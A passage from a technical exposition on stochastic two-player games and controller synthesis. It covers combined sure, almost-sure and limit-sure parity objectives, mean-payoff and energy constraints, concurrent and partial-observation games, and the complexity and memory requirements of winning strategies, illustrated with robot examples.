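The polynomial bound doesn't yet make any tool faster. In Lu and colleagues' version of the search, the number of queries is proportional to d^60 times a factor that grows with the precision. The constants are also enormous, because every level of the search repeats the next one at least 524,289 times. The corridor has only four vertices with unknown values, but the search would need eleven levels and more than 10^62 queries. Value iteration needed 53 updates there, and strategy iteration needed two evaluations.

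The constants in the proof were chosen for convenience, and later versions may reduce them considerably. In linear programming, the first polynomial algorithm was too slow for most practical work, but later ones became standard. For now, the running times in the previous section are a better guide for choosing a tool than the worst-case bounds. This also holds for qualitative analysis, where the direct recursion was much faster than a solver with a better worst-case bound.

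Worst-case bounds also don't explain why strategy iteration works so well. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) prove that variants of strategy iteration solve games without chance in polynomial time on average when small random errors are added to the rewards. This holds even if an adversary designs the game before the errors are added. The result suggests that the hard examples depend on finely tuned rewards, which are unlikely to occur in a model built from measurements.

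The explanation doesn't extend to games with chance. Asadi and colleagues cite Christ and Yannakakis, who constructed Markov decision processes on which strategy iteration takes more than polynomial time even after such random changes. Strategy iteration must therefore perform well on the stochastic benchmark models for another reason, perhaps because engineers' models rarely contain the long chains of dependent choices found in these constructions.

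## Combining several requirements in one strategy

There may be no strategy that meets two requirements together, even if each is achievable on its own. Suppose a delivery robot must never touch a wall, on any play, and must deliver its parcel with probability 1. It starts in a yard, where it can wait or drive up a narrow ramp. On the ramp, it touches the wall with probability 0.1, but it always goes on to deliver the parcel. Waiting forever meets the first requirement and driving at once meets the second, but no strategy meets both, because every strategy that leaves the yard allows a play that touches the wall.

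Safety requirements are easy to combine with others. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) proves that an algorithm can delete every vertex from which the controller can't stay safe and then check the other requirements on the remaining graph. In the original corridor, this leaves only the detour. In the yard, it deletes the ramp, and no path to the goal remains.

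Requirements about the infinite future are harder to combine. No single move violates "report infinitely often", so an algorithm can't enforce it by deleting vertices.

### Which pairs reduce to a single requirement

Chatterjee and Piterman went through all pairs of sure, almost-sure and limit-sure requirements for two parity objectives A and B.

| Requirement on A | Requirement on B | Equivalent single requirement |
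|---|---|---|
| sure | sure | "A and B" surely |
| almost sure | almost sure | "A and B" almost surely |
| almost sure | limit-sure | "A and B" almost surely |
| limit-sure | limit-sure | "A and B" almost surely |
| sure | almost sure | none |
| sure | limit-sure | none |

If a strategy makes requirements A and B each fail with probability 0, the probability that at least one of them fails is also 0. If each fails with probability at most ε, at least one fails with probability at most 2ε. If such a strategy exists for every ε > 0, the value of "A and B" is 1, and in finite turn-based games some strategy satisfies both with probability 1.

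"A and B" is itself a parity objective, but only on a larger graph. Doyen and Guha construct this graph by adding a register for each even priority a of A. The register stores the highest B-priority since the last visit to a vertex with A-priority a. Let D be the highest B-priority, rounded up to an even number. A vertex with A-priority a gets the new priority

- a(D + 2)/2 + r if a is even, where r is the number in the register for a;
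- (a(D + 2) + D)/2 if a is odd.

A higher A-priority always leads to a higher new priority. If the highest recurring A-priority is even, the register determines whether the new priority is also even.

The patrol robot must visit a left and a right dock infinitely often. The left dock has priority 2 in A, the right dock has priority 2 in B, and all other priorities are 1. If the robot alternates between the docks, the register contains 2 whenever it returns to the left dock, so the new priority is 4 + 2 = 6 and the robot wins. If it always turns left, the register contains 1, so the new priority is 4 + 1 = 5 and the robot loses.

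If the priorities go up to d₁ in A and d₂ in B, the graph grows by a factor of about √min(d₁^d₂, d₂^d₁). For d₁ = 4 and d₂ = 10, this is 100. The factor is polynomial if either objective has a fixed number of priorities, whereas the usual conversion through Streett objectives gives exponential growth even then.

### Why the controller may need infinite memory

Suppose a robot must report to its control room infinitely often on every play. Its radio transmits each report with probability 1/2. A satellite phone always works, but the robot must use it only finitely often, with probability 1.

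| Vertex | Owner | Sure priority | Almost-sure priority | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | controller | 1 | 0 | radio, to r; satellite, to sat |
| r | chance | 1 | 0 | to received with probability 1/2; to base with probability 1/2 |
| received | controller | 2 | 0 | to base |
| sat | controller | 2 | 1 | to base |

"Always radio" meets both requirements with probability 1, but it allows a play on which every radio transmission fails. "Always satellite" reports infinitely often on every play but violates the other requirement. No strategy can meet both requirements surely, because if every radio transmission fails, the robot has to keep using the satellite to report infinitely often.

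*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Berthon, Randour and Raskin, 2017) gives a winning strategy for a graph of this shape. In round i, the robot tries the radio up to i times. If all i attempts fail, it uses the satellite once. Round i + 1 then begins. Every round ends with a report, so the robot reports infinitely often on every play. It uses the satellite in round i with probability 2^−i. These probabilities add up to 1, so over the entire infinite play the robot uses the satellite once on average, and with probability 1 it does so only finitely often. With probability 0.289, it never uses the satellite.

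A strategy with m memory states can't achieve this. If it allowed m + 1 failed transmissions in a row without a satellite call, some memory state would occur twice at base. The robot could then repeat the same moves forever, and one allowed play would contain no further reports. The strategy must therefore call the satellite after at most m failures in a row. From any point on, the probability of a satellite call within the next m attempts is at least 2^−m, so with probability 1 the robot calls the satellite infinitely often.

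In practice, this infinite memory consists of two counters, one for rounds and one for attempts, and each needs only about 20 bits for a million rounds. A fixed limit may also be good enough. A robot that calls after 20 failures in a row makes infinitely many calls, but at one transmission per minute it calls only about once every four years.

Beyond-worst-case synthesis combines a guarantee against every possible behaviour of the environment with good performance when the environment is random. Bruyère and colleagues introduced it for average rewards and shortest paths. With averages, a controller can make up for a stretch of poor performance later. Berthon and colleagues point out that this generally doesn't work with parity, because later success can't cancel a bad priority that keeps recurring.

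### Getting close to probability 1

Suppose the robot in the original corridor can also park at s0 for good. It must end every play at goal or parked, and should deliver with the highest possible probability. If it takes the detour up to N times and then parks, it delivers with probability at least 1 − 2^−N, so seven detours are enough for 99%. It can't guarantee that every play ends at goal or parked and also deliver with probability 1, because to avoid circling forever it must eventually park if it keeps failing to deliver, and so it might park without having delivered.

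Limit-sure and almost-sure winning therefore differ once a sure requirement is added. Chatterjee and Piterman give an example of this kind and show how to handle the limit-sure version in Markov decision processes. They first find the region from which the controller can meet the sure and almost-sure requirements together. In the corridor, with a vehicle that always blocks, this region contains only the vertex goal. They then find the vertices from which the controller can reach this region with probability 1 without leaving the sure winning region. From these vertices, the controller can try to reach the region for long enough and, if it fails, switch to a strategy that meets the sure requirement.

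The same idea works for probability thresholds. Berthon and colleagues show that if the highest possible probability of reaching a target is above c, a controller can reach it with probability above c and still satisfy a parity objective surely, as long as it starts in the sure winning region for the parity objective and never leaves it. Finite memory is enough.

### The complexity of sure plus almost-sure parity

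For Markov decision processes, Berthon and colleagues proved that the sure-almost-sure problem is in NP and coNP. The same is true if the second parity objective only has to hold with a given probability.

In games, the problem is coNP-complete. Chatterjee and Piterman prove that if the controller can't win, the environment has a memoryless strategy that defeats every controller strategy. This strategy is part of a certificate that the controller can't win, because fixing it leaves a Markov decision process to check. Deciding whether a controller can surely satisfy two parity objectives is already coNP-complete in games without chance, so chance is not the source of the hardness. The polynomial-time algorithms for single parity objectives therefore don't extend to this problem unless P equals NP.

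If the controller may use only finite memory, the problem is still coNP-complete, but there is a more direct algorithm. Chatterjee and Piterman replace each chance vertex with the gadget for almost-sure winning and give every vertex in the gadget the chance vertex's priority for the sure objective. The controller then has to satisfy both parity objectives surely in a game without chance.

In the reporting example, the environment wins this game by always naming 0. The controller must answer 1 to get a radio report through, and a satellite call also has almost-sure priority 1. Reporting infinitely often therefore makes 1 the highest recurring almost-sure priority. This confirms that no finite-memory strategy works.

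### A recursive algorithm and its strategy

The coNP method for general strategies tries every memoryless environment strategy and doesn't construct a controller. Doyen and Guha's algorithm from January 2026 constructs one without trying them all. In the version below, SureAttr_C is the controller's sure attractor. When the algorithm removes A or B, it redirects the chance edges that led there to a sink where the controller wins. The sets that the algorithm tests or returns exclude this sink.

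```
Solve(G)
    if G is empty: return empty
    d := highest priority of the sure condition in G
    if d is even
        G := vertices from which the controller can win
             both conditions almost surely
        A := SureAttr_C(vertices with priority d)
        L := vertices of G \ A that are not in Solve(G \ A)
        if L is empty: return G
        return Solve(G \ PosAttr_E(L))
    if d is odd
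        W := Solve(G \ PosAttr_E(vertices with priority d))
        B := SureAttr_C(W and the sink)
        if B is empty: return empty
        return B ∪ Solve(G \ B)
```

The published pseudocode tests W instead of B and counts the sink as part of W, so it never terminates on some very small games. In one such game, a chance vertex with sure priority 1 leads either to itself or to an absorbing vertex with priority 0.

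If d is even and L is empty, the controller wins from every vertex by switching between three strategies. It normally follows one that wins both conditions almost surely. If an odd priority has occurred N times without a higher one, the sure condition looks at risk, so the controller forces a visit to priority d if it is inside A and follows the strategy from the recursive call if it is outside. After a visit to d, it returns to the first strategy.

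The controller increases N over time, so that the probability of the ith switch is below 2^−i whatever the environment does. It then switches only finitely often with probability 1, and the almost-sure condition holds. In the reporting example, A contains every vertex, so the three strategies reduce to two, "always radio" and "use the satellite".

The algorithm also shows how much memory the controller needs in special cases. A coBüchi objective requires the play to visit a given set only finitely often. The number of vertices is n, and the highest sure priority is d.

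| Sure condition | Almost-sure condition | Memory needed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| coBüchi | parity | none | NP and coNP |
| parity | Büchi | O(n·d) states | NP and coNP |
| Büchi | coBüchi | infinite | polynomial |
| parity, fixed number of priorities | parity | infinite | NP and coNP |
| parity | parity, fixed number of priorities | infinite | NP and coNP |
| parity | parity | infinite | coNP-complete |

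A Büchi condition needs only finite memory because the controller doesn't have to increase N. After each visit to priority d, it follows an almost-sure Büchi strategy for n moves, which reaches the target with at least some fixed positive probability. If the controller makes infinitely many such attempts, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them succeed.

The polynomial-time algorithms for parity games that appeared later in 2026 improve several of these bounds. If the sure condition has a fixed number of priorities, the recursion makes polynomially many calls, each solving an almost-sure parity game of polynomial size, so the whole algorithm takes polynomial time. For sure parity with almost-sure Büchi, finite memory is enough, so the gadget applies and produces a parity game of polynomial size. Neither argument covers an almost-sure coBüchi condition combined with a sure condition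 that has many priorities.

### Adding a long-run average

A mean-payoff parity objective requires the controller to satisfy a parity objective and keep its long-run average reward at or above a threshold. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every move it spends sorting parcels and nothing during an inspection, which takes two moves. It must go for inspection infinitely often and still average 1 in the long run. It can do so by sorting for k moves before the kth inspection. After K inspections, its average is (K + 1)/(K + 5), which tends to 1.

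With finite memory, inspections would take up a fixed share of the robot's time, and the average would stay below 1. The controller can therefore need infinite memory even in a game without chance. If an average of 0.99 were enough, the robot could sort for 198 moves between inspections.

Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues prove in *Perfect-Information Stochastic Mean-Payoff Parity Games* that deciding whether the controller can achieve a mean-payoff parity objective with at least a given probability is in NP and coNP. The environment has a memoryless optimal strategy. The controller may need infinite memory, but its strategy combines memoryless strategies in a way that a short certificate can describe.

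Suppose the threshold is 0, the highest priority d is even, and the controller can win almost surely from every vertex. The controller then repeats three phases:

1. It follows a memoryless strategy for the average reward alone.
2. While the play is outside its positive attractor to priority d, it follows a strategy that wins both conditions there.
3. When the play enters the attractor, it tries to reach priority d for at most n moves.

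If the play keeps entering the attractor, then with probability 1 infinitely many attempts reach priority d. The first phase gets longer each time to limit the effect of earlier losses on the average. If the play has lasted j moves and no reward exceeds W in absolute value, the total so far is at least −jW. The next first phase lasts at least j²·W moves, so by the end of that phase these losses lower the average by at most 1/j.

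Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm for almost-sure winning. With d priorities, it takes O(d·n^(2d)) times as long as finding the almost-sure winning region for the average reward alone. For a fixed number of priorities, the running time is now polynomial, since the 2026 algorithms compute mean-payoff values in polynomial time. Repeatedly removing all vertices with a value below the threshold, together with the environment's positive attractor to them, leaves the almost-sure region.

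Unlike almost-sure parity, this problem depends on the exact probabilities. If each move gives a reward of 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, the average reward is 2p − 1, which is at least 0 only if p is at least 1/2.

### A battery that must never run out

A controller can achieve a good average reward and still run short of energy temporarily, and a robot can't recover once its battery is empty. An energy parity objective requires the controller to satisfy a parity objective while the starting energy plus the rewards so far never falls below 0.

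The next example is adapted from *Simple Stochastic Games with Almost-Sure Energy-Parity Objectives are in NP and coNP* (Mayr, Schewe and colleagues, 2021). A robot in a field can charge from a solar panel, which gains it one unit of energy with probability 2/3 and loses it one with probability 1/3. It can also drive to a workshop, which uses two units. There, a technician controlled by the environment either gives it two units or gives it three and sets off an alarm. The alarm has priority 3 and everything else has priority 2, so the alarm may sound only finitely often.

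If the robot starts with at least two units, it wins almost surely by using the solar panel when it has three or more units and driving to the workshop when it has two. From a level k above 2, the probability x(k) of ever falling to 2 satisfies x(k) = ⅔·x(k + 1) + ⅓·x(k − 1) with x(2) = 1, which gives x(k) = 2^−(k − 2). From level 3, the robot therefore has a probability of ½ of never needing the workshop again.

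If the technician always gives two units, the robot stays at level 2 without any alarms and wins. Each alarm raises the level to 3, so the probability of more than k alarms is at most 2^−k, and with probability 1 the alarm sounds only finitely often. If the robot starts with only one unit, it has too few units to use the workshop, and it runs out after two solar losses in a row, which have probability 1/9.

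The robot must track its energy level, which can grow without limit. With only m memory states, it would have to visit the workshop after at most m solar losses in a row, since otherwise the same losing moves could repeat until the battery was empty. Such runs of losses occur infinitely often with probability 1, and the technician can set off the alarm each time.

Mayr and colleagues generalise this combination of two modes. In Gain mode, the controller satisfies the parity objective with probability 1 and prevents the energy from falling without limit, but the battery may run out. In Bailout mode, the battery never runs out, and the environment must either let the energy rise high enough for the controller to return to Gain mode or let the controller satisfy the parity objective with bounded losses. The controller wins almost surely if it has enough energy to start in Bailout mode and can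 stay among vertices where both modes are available. Gain mode succeeds with probability at least 1/2 from a high enough energy level, so the controller switches modes only finitely often with probability 1.

The resulting problem is in NP and coNP, as are deciding whether some starting level is enough and whether a given level is the lowest that is enough. If the specification also limits how far the energy may fall over any stretch of play, finite memory suffices, but the robot in the example can no longer win. In 2021, no pseudo-polynomial algorithm (one that is fast when the rewards are small numbers) was known for energy parity. Finding one would have put parity games in polynomial time, but that is no longer a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists.

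### Several qualitative requirements at once

Graf and colleagues study specifications that combine any number of reachability and safety objectives, each of which must hold with probability 1 or with positive probability.

Several positive-probability requirements are easy to combine if randomisation is allowed. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, one leading to room A and the other to room B, and both rooms are dead ends. If it must have some chance of visiting each room, no pure strategy works, because a pure strategy always picks the same door, but tossing a coin does. In general, the controller takes one strategy for each requirement and picks among them at random at the start, so each requirement holds with positive probability.

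To satisfy several probability-1 reachability requirements, the controller has to remember which targets it has visited. With 20 targets there are 2^20, or about a million, combinations. But the list of visited targets only grows, so a path without repetitions has a length polynomial in the size of the original graph. An algorithm can search these paths one at a time without storing the whole enlarged graph, which puts the problem in PSPACE.

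To also require reaching a set T with positive probability, the algorithm restricts the enlarged graph to the region where the controller can meet all probability-1 requirements. It then lets the controller choose the moves at chance vertices and checks whether the controller can force a visit to T. If a chance move in the real game differs from the one the controller chose, the controller stops trying to reach T and switches to its strategy for the other requirements.

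| Specification | Does one player always have a winning strategy? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| all requirements joined by "and", or all by "or" | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "and" and "or" mixed, with only probability-1 or only positive-probability requirements | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "and", "or" and both kinds of requirement mixed, but no positive-probability safety | no | NEXPTIME-complete |
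| everything mixed | no | NEXPTIME-hard, possibly undecidable |

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Specifications of the form "if these assumptions hold, the system gives these guarantees" can fall into the hard classes because the "if" negates the assumptions, and negating a probability-1 requirement gives a positive-probability requirement.

In some games, neither player has a winning strategy. Suppose the robot goes either to room L or to a gate, where the environment sends it to room A or room B. The robot must reach A with probability 1, or reach both L and B with positive probability. If the robot always goes to the gate, the environment wins by sending it to B. If it sometimes goes to L, the environment wins by always choosing A. The environment has no winning strategy either. If it always chooses A, the robot wins by always going to the gate, and if it sometimes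 chooses B, the robot wins by randomizing between L and the gate. Sure-almost-sure parity games, by contrast, are determined, meaning that one player always has a winning strategy.

The proof of NEXPTIME-hardness relies on the ability of such specifications to link choices on different plays. A random move sends the play into one of several branches, and in each branch the controller sees a different selection of the environment's choices before making its own. The specification forces each player to make the same choices in every branch.

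Without positive-probability safety, the controller needs to remember only which vertices it has visited, and it can choose uniformly among a set of edges. With positive-probability safety, the exact probabilities of its choices can matter. For example, if a robot in a safe room leaves with probability 1/k at step k, for k = 2, 3 and so on, it eventually leaves with probability 1. If it leaves with probability 1/k² instead, it stays forever with probability 1/2, even though the same moves are possible at every step. Graf and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can decide the general case.

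## Simultaneous moves, hidden information and several agents

In the games so far, the players took turns and saw the whole graph. This is why a controller with a parity objective needs neither memory nor randomisation, and why it wins almost surely whenever it wins limit-surely. Both conclusions can fail if two components act at the same time, or if a robot can't see part of its surroundings.

### When both players choose at once

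In a concurrent game, the controller and the environment each pick a move at every state without seeing the other's choice. The two moves together determine the next state, or a probability distribution over next states. The model suits synchronous hardware and other systems whose parts all update on the same clock tick. A turn-based game is the special case in which only one player has a choice at each state.

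De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman begin *Concurrent Reachability Games* with a snowball fight. In each round, the controller throws at the left or right window while the environment stands behind one of them. The controller wins if it hits, and after a miss they play another round. Every pure strategy fails against an environment that knows the strategy and always stands behind the other window. If the controller instead tosses a coin before each throw, it hits with probability ½ in every round, so it wins almost surely, but not surely, since all its throws may miss.

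With a single throw, the value is ½ even though the game has no chance vertices. In a turn-based reachability game without chance, every value is 0 or 1.

Randomisation helps because the controller picks its move only when the environment can no longer react to it. The environment must therefore be unable to predict the random numbers. A controller that draws them from a generator with a known seed is in effect playing a pure strategy.

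### Hide or run

In another game from the same paper, the controller hides behind a hill and wants to get home. The environment has one snowball.

| | Environment waits | Environment throws |
|---|---|---|
| Controller hides | they play another round | the snowball misses and the controller gets home |
| Controller runs | the controller gets home | the snowball hits and the controller loses |

Suppose the controller runs with probability p in every round. If the environment throws in round k, the controller loses only if it first runs in that round, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). This is largest for k = 1, where it equals p. If the environment never throws, the controller gets home with probability 1. The strategy therefore guarantees a probability of exactly 1 − p of getting home. With p = 0.01, this is 0.99, but the controller needs 100 rounds on average if the environment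 never throws.

The controller wins limit-surely but not almost surely, because no strategy guarantees a win with probability 1. If the controller never runs, the environment can wait forever. If the controller runs with positive probability in some round, the environment can throw in the first such round.

One environment strategy prevents every controller from winning almost surely. The environment decides at the start when to throw, choosing round k with probability 2^−(k+1) and "never" with probability ½. A controller that never runs stays behind the hill forever with probability ½, and the snowball hits any other controller with positive probability.

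This strategy must count rounds without limit, and no finite-memory strategy can replace it. With finite memory, the throwing probabilities would eventually repeat in a cycle. If a throw is possible somewhere in the cycle, the controller can hide until it happens. If no throw is possible, the controller can wait for the cycle to begin and then run. In both cases it gets home with probability 1.

The optimality equations change too. Each state now has a small matrix game in place of a maximum or minimum. If x is the value behind the hill, the matrix entries are x and 1 for hiding, and 1 and 0 for running. The controller does best to run with the probability that makes waiting and throwing equally good for the environment, which gives

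x = 1/(2 − x).

The only solution is x = 1. Value iteration starts from 0 and reaches k/(k + 1) after k updates, so it takes 999,999 updates to come within a millionth of the value. Knowing the exact value also isn't enough to find a good strategy. For x = 1, always hiding is optimal in the matrix, but a controller that always hides never gets home if the environment waits.

### Finding the winning states

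Sure winning is the easiest case because randomisation doesn't help. An algorithm can let the environment see the controller's move before choosing its own, and compute an attractor in linear time.

For almost-sure reachability, de Alfaro and his co-authors use a loop like the one for turn-based games, but it removes moves as well as states:

1. Find the largest set C of non-target states in which the environment can keep the play if the controller uses only its remaining moves. At each state of C, the environment needs one move that works against all of them.
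2. Remove C and all states from which the controller can't be certain to avoid C.
3. Remove every controller move that might lead to a removed state.

When the loop has nothing more to remove, the controller wins from the remaining states by choosing uniformly among its remaining moves. In the snowball fight at the windows, no single position protects the environment against both throws, so the loop removes nothing. In hide-or-run, the loop first removes the state after a hit, and then the move "run". The environment can now keep the play behind the hill by waiting, so the next round removes the state behind the hill too.

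For limit-sure reachability, the controller may take a risk if it is small enough compared with the chance of escape. Suppose the controller runs with probability ε and the environment throws with probability q. In one round, the controller escapes with probability ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q and loses with probability εq. The ratio of escape to loss probability is lowest at q = 1, where it is (1 − ε)/ε. This ratio is 99 for ε = 0.01 and grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

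The algorithm finds such states by labelling moves. Controller moves without risk get label 0, and so do the environment moves against which they allow an escape. A controller move gets the next label if it is risky only against environment moves already labelled, and any unlabelled environment moves against which it allows an escape get the same label. Behind the hill, "hide" and "throw" get label 0, and "run" and "wait" get label 1. If every environment move gets a label, the controller can escape by playing moves with label i with probability about ε^i.

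Both loops take quadratic time in the size of the game, and neither uses the exact transition probabilities.

### Tiny probabilities and irrational values

When many states each require such small probabilities, the powers can multiply. A strategy that comes close to the value may need probabilities around 2^−(2^n), which have exponentially many digits, so a list of them is too long to serve as a certificate.

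Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, solve this problem by writing numbers as sums and differences of powers of two. For example, ½ − 2^−1024 has 1,023 significant binary digits but only two terms. Their certificate contains a strategy for each player, with lower and upper bounds on what each strategy achieves. To check the bounds, an algorithm fixes one strategy, applies the optimality equations of the remaining Markov decision process once, and verifies that no lower bound falls and no upper bound rises.

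Deciding whether the value is at least α + ε or at most α − ε, given that one of these holds, is therefore in both NP and coNP. This also holds for parity objectives. Earlier methods needed a solver for NP-complete problems to check a certificate.

The 2026 polynomial-time method for contractions works for simultaneous-move games with an ordinary discount factor, but it doesn't solve the games considered here in polynomial time. It would have to add a doubly exponentially small probability of stopping, which takes exponentially many digits to write, and its running time grows with the number of digits.

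Comparing the value with an exact threshold is harder, partly because the value can be irrational. Suppose the controller freezes with probability ½ whenever it hides and the environment waits. The equation becomes x = 1/(2 − x/2), so the value is 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and the controller's best strategy is to run with probability √2 − 1.

Values can also be extremely close to the threshold. Asadi and Chatterjee construct states whose values are products of other states' rescaled values. Squaring ten times produces a value that exceeds ½ by only 2^−3070. Games with such states can encode any short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, so the threshold problem is at least as hard as finding the sign of the result.

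They also prove that a "yes" and a "no" can each be expressed as the existence of a real solution to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities. Meiburg's *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (2026) places all problems of deciding whether such a solution exists in the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions.

### What parity objectives demand

Suppose the controller returns to the hill after each trip, faces a new snowball and must get home infinitely often. A fixed probability p of running no longer works, because if the environment always throws at once, the controller survives k trips with probability (1 − p)^k, which tends to 0. For p = 0.01, it survives 1,000 trips with probability about 0.00004.

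De Alfaro and Henzinger reduce p, the probability that the controller runs, from trip to trip, so that trip i succeeds with probability at least (1 − ε)^(1/2^i). The exponents ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the probability that all trips succeed is at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, the controller runs with probability 0.051 on the first trip, 0.026 on the second and 0.0001 on the tenth. The controller needs unlimited memory to count the trips and unlimited precision for the probabilities.

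No physical device has either. Chatterjee (2011), in *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games*, determined what a controller can still achieve under various restrictions.

| Restriction on the controller | Enough for almost-sure winning | Enough for limit-sure winning |
|---|---|---|
| pure strategies | no memory | same winning states as almost-sure |
| bounded precision | uniform choices, no memory | same winning states as almost-sure |
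| finite memory | uniform choices, no memory | unlimited precision, no memory |
| none | infinite memory and unlimited precision | infinite memory and unlimited precision |

Finite memory is therefore no better than none, and a controller with bounded precision can do equally well by choosing uniformly among a suitable set of moves. But the controller loses some winning states under these restrictions. In the original hide-or-run game, a controller with bounded precision no longer wins limit-surely. For 2d priorities, the winning states under each restriction can be computed in O(n^(2d+3)) time, where n is the size of the game.

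### What the controller thinks possible

Suppose a machine has a fault in circuit A or circuit B, and a repair robot can't see which. If the robot resets the faulty circuit, the machine works again with probability ½. Otherwise nothing visible happens.

A partial-observation game divides the vertices into groups, called observations, and the controller sees only the group that contains the current vertex. In each round, the controller picks an action, the environment picks an edge and chance draws the next vertex. The controller must behave the same way after any two histories with the same observations and actions. Simultaneous moves are a special case, because the environment can move first and hide its choice from the controller.

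The controller's belief is the set of vertices the game could be in, given the controller's past observations and actions. After action a and observation o, the new belief is the set of vertices in o that a can lead to from some vertex in the old belief. The robot's belief is {A, B} until the machine works.

For sure winning, the subset construction turns each belief into a vertex of a larger game with full observation, in which an opponent picks the next observation. Deciding whether a player can surely win is EXPTIME-complete for reachability, safety and parity objectives, where EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger write in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* that it makes no difference how much the environment sees, because the environment can defeat a losing strategy just by counting moves.

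This construction doesn't work for almost-sure winning. If an opponent decides whether a reset succeeds, the robot seems unable to win. If chance decides, "always reset A" seems to win, although it never repairs a fault in B. The algorithm therefore has to keep track of pairs (B, v), where v is the true vertex and B the controller's belief. For reachability, it starts with all beliefs and repeats these steps:

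1. At each remaining belief, allow the actions after which every possible observation leads to a remaining belief.
2. Let the controller choose uniformly among the allowed actions, and compute the pairs from which the play reaches the target with positive probability, whatever the environment does.
3. Remove each belief B that contains a vertex v for which (B, v) is not among these pairs.

The loop must remove the whole belief because the true vertex may be v and the controller can't tell. When the loop stops, the play has a positive chance of reaching the target from every remaining pair, so repeated attempts succeed with probability 1. In the robot example, both resets are allowed. One helps if the fault is in A and the other if it is in B, so the loop keeps the belief {A, B}. If resetting a healthy circuit destroyed the machine, neither reset would be allowed and the loop would remove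 the belief.

A game with n vertices has up to n·2^(n−1) pairs of a vertex and a belief containing it, or about 10 million for n = 20. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some games require exponential time. But all vertices in a belief share the same observation, so the number of pairs depends mainly on the size of the largest group of vertices with the same observation. If 1,000 vertices form 100 groups of ten, there are at most 512,000 pairs.

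### Pure and randomised strategies

If the fault stays where it is, the robot can win almost surely without randomising, by resetting A and B alternately. The probability that the machine is still broken after 2k attempts is 2^−k. The robot has to remember which circuit it reset last, because its belief is always {A, B} and a pure strategy based only on the belief would reset the same circuit every time.

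If the environment can move the fault between attempts, every pure strategy fails, because the environment can always move the fault to the circuit that the robot won't reset next. Tossing a coin still works, and each attempt succeeds with probability ¼.

A randomising controller that can't see which action it has drawn knows less about the current vertex, and strategies based only on belief are again not enough. For almost-sure winning, *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* proves that this case is equivalent to that of pure strategies. The table gives the complexity for reachability and Büchi objectives.

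| Who has incomplete information | Randomised, sees its own draws | Pure, or randomised without seeing its draws |
|---|---|---|
| controller | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| both players | 2EXPTIME-complete | open |

In the open case, finite memory is enough, but the amount needed can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. A pure strategy can need this much even when the controller sees everything and only the environment has incomplete information.

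*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) still lists almost-sure reachability as an open problem for such games. The paper proves that these games are equivalent to decision processes with hidden states and imprecisely known probabilities, so the same limits apply to those processes.

### Where no algorithm exists

Suppose a machine dries and ships parts but has no moisture sensor. Each drying cycle dries a wet part with probability ½. The machine must ship infinitely many parts, and with probability 1 only finitely many of them may be wet. This is a parity objective with priority 3 for shipping a wet part, 2 for shipping a dry one and 1 for everything else.

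If the machine runs k cycles before shipment k, that part is still wet with probability 2^−k. These probabilities add up to 1, so with probability 1 it ships only finitely many wet parts. With finite memory, the number of cycles per part would stay below some limit, and the machine would ship infinitely many wet parts.

No algorithm can decide in general whether some infinite-memory strategy wins almost surely, even when the controller sees nothing, faces no opponent and only has to visit a given set finitely often. The survey by Chatterjee and colleagues traces the proof to a problem about machines that read a word and accept it with some probability. No algorithm can always tell whether some word is accepted with probability above 1 − ε or every word is accepted with probability at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. For controllers that see nothing, limit-sure reachability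 and comparing a value with a threshold are also undecidable.

The problem becomes easier if the controller may use only finite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that almost-sure and positive winning are then EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives, as long as the environment sees everything. If some finite-memory strategy wins, so does one with exponentially many memory states. Their proof uses the gadget to replace chance vertices, then translates the resulting game into an automaton on infinite trees.

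Threshold problems remain undecidable for finite-memory strategies. If the designer fixes the number of memory states in advance, the value can be approximated. Asadi and Chatterjee's certificates apply here if the environment sees both the vertex and the controller's memory. Without this condition, approximating the value is NP-hard and coNP-hard even for memoryless strategies.

Another approach is to restrict the model. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies decision processes in which the controller keeps learning the exact state at random times. Almost-sure winning for parity objectives is EXPTIME-complete there, and limit-sure winning is the same as almost-sure winning. If the drying machine had an indicator light that worked in one cycle out of ten, it could wait to ship each part until the light showed that the part was dry. The machine would then never ship a wet part and would need no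 counter.

### Treating many agents as two

A system with several agents becomes a two-player game if the designer divides them into two coalitions. The agents under the designer's control act as one controller, and all the others act as one environment. A coalition's move combines one move from each member, so a coalition of ten agents with four moves each has 4^10 (about a million) joint moves. Tools that answer questions about coalitions, such as PRISM-games, rely on this reduction to two players.

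Merging the other agents into one environment is pessimistic but safe, because a guarantee against opponents that cooperate perfectly also holds if they don't. Merging the designer's own agents is optimistic, because it assumes that they pursue the same objective and share everything they observe.

Cooperating agents may also have to share their random draws. Suppose two robots must choose the same door out of two, while an opponent blocks one of the doors. If the robots choose by a shared coin flip, they get through with probability ½. If each flips its own coin, both pick the open door with probability only ¼, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees more.

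### Controllers with different information

If the controllers can't share what they see, synthesis can become undecidable even without chance. Pnueli and Rosner proved this in 1990 for two controllers that each receive private signals. They did so by forcing both controllers to simulate a Turing machine.

The environment sends requests to each controller separately. A controller answers each request with a configuration, a full description of the machine's memory and state, one symbol at a time. The specification has four rules:

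- The answer to a first request is the machine's starting configuration.
- If both controllers answer at the same time and have had equally many requests, their answers are identical.
- If one controller is a single request ahead, its answer is the configuration that follows the other's.
- No answer shows the machine halting.

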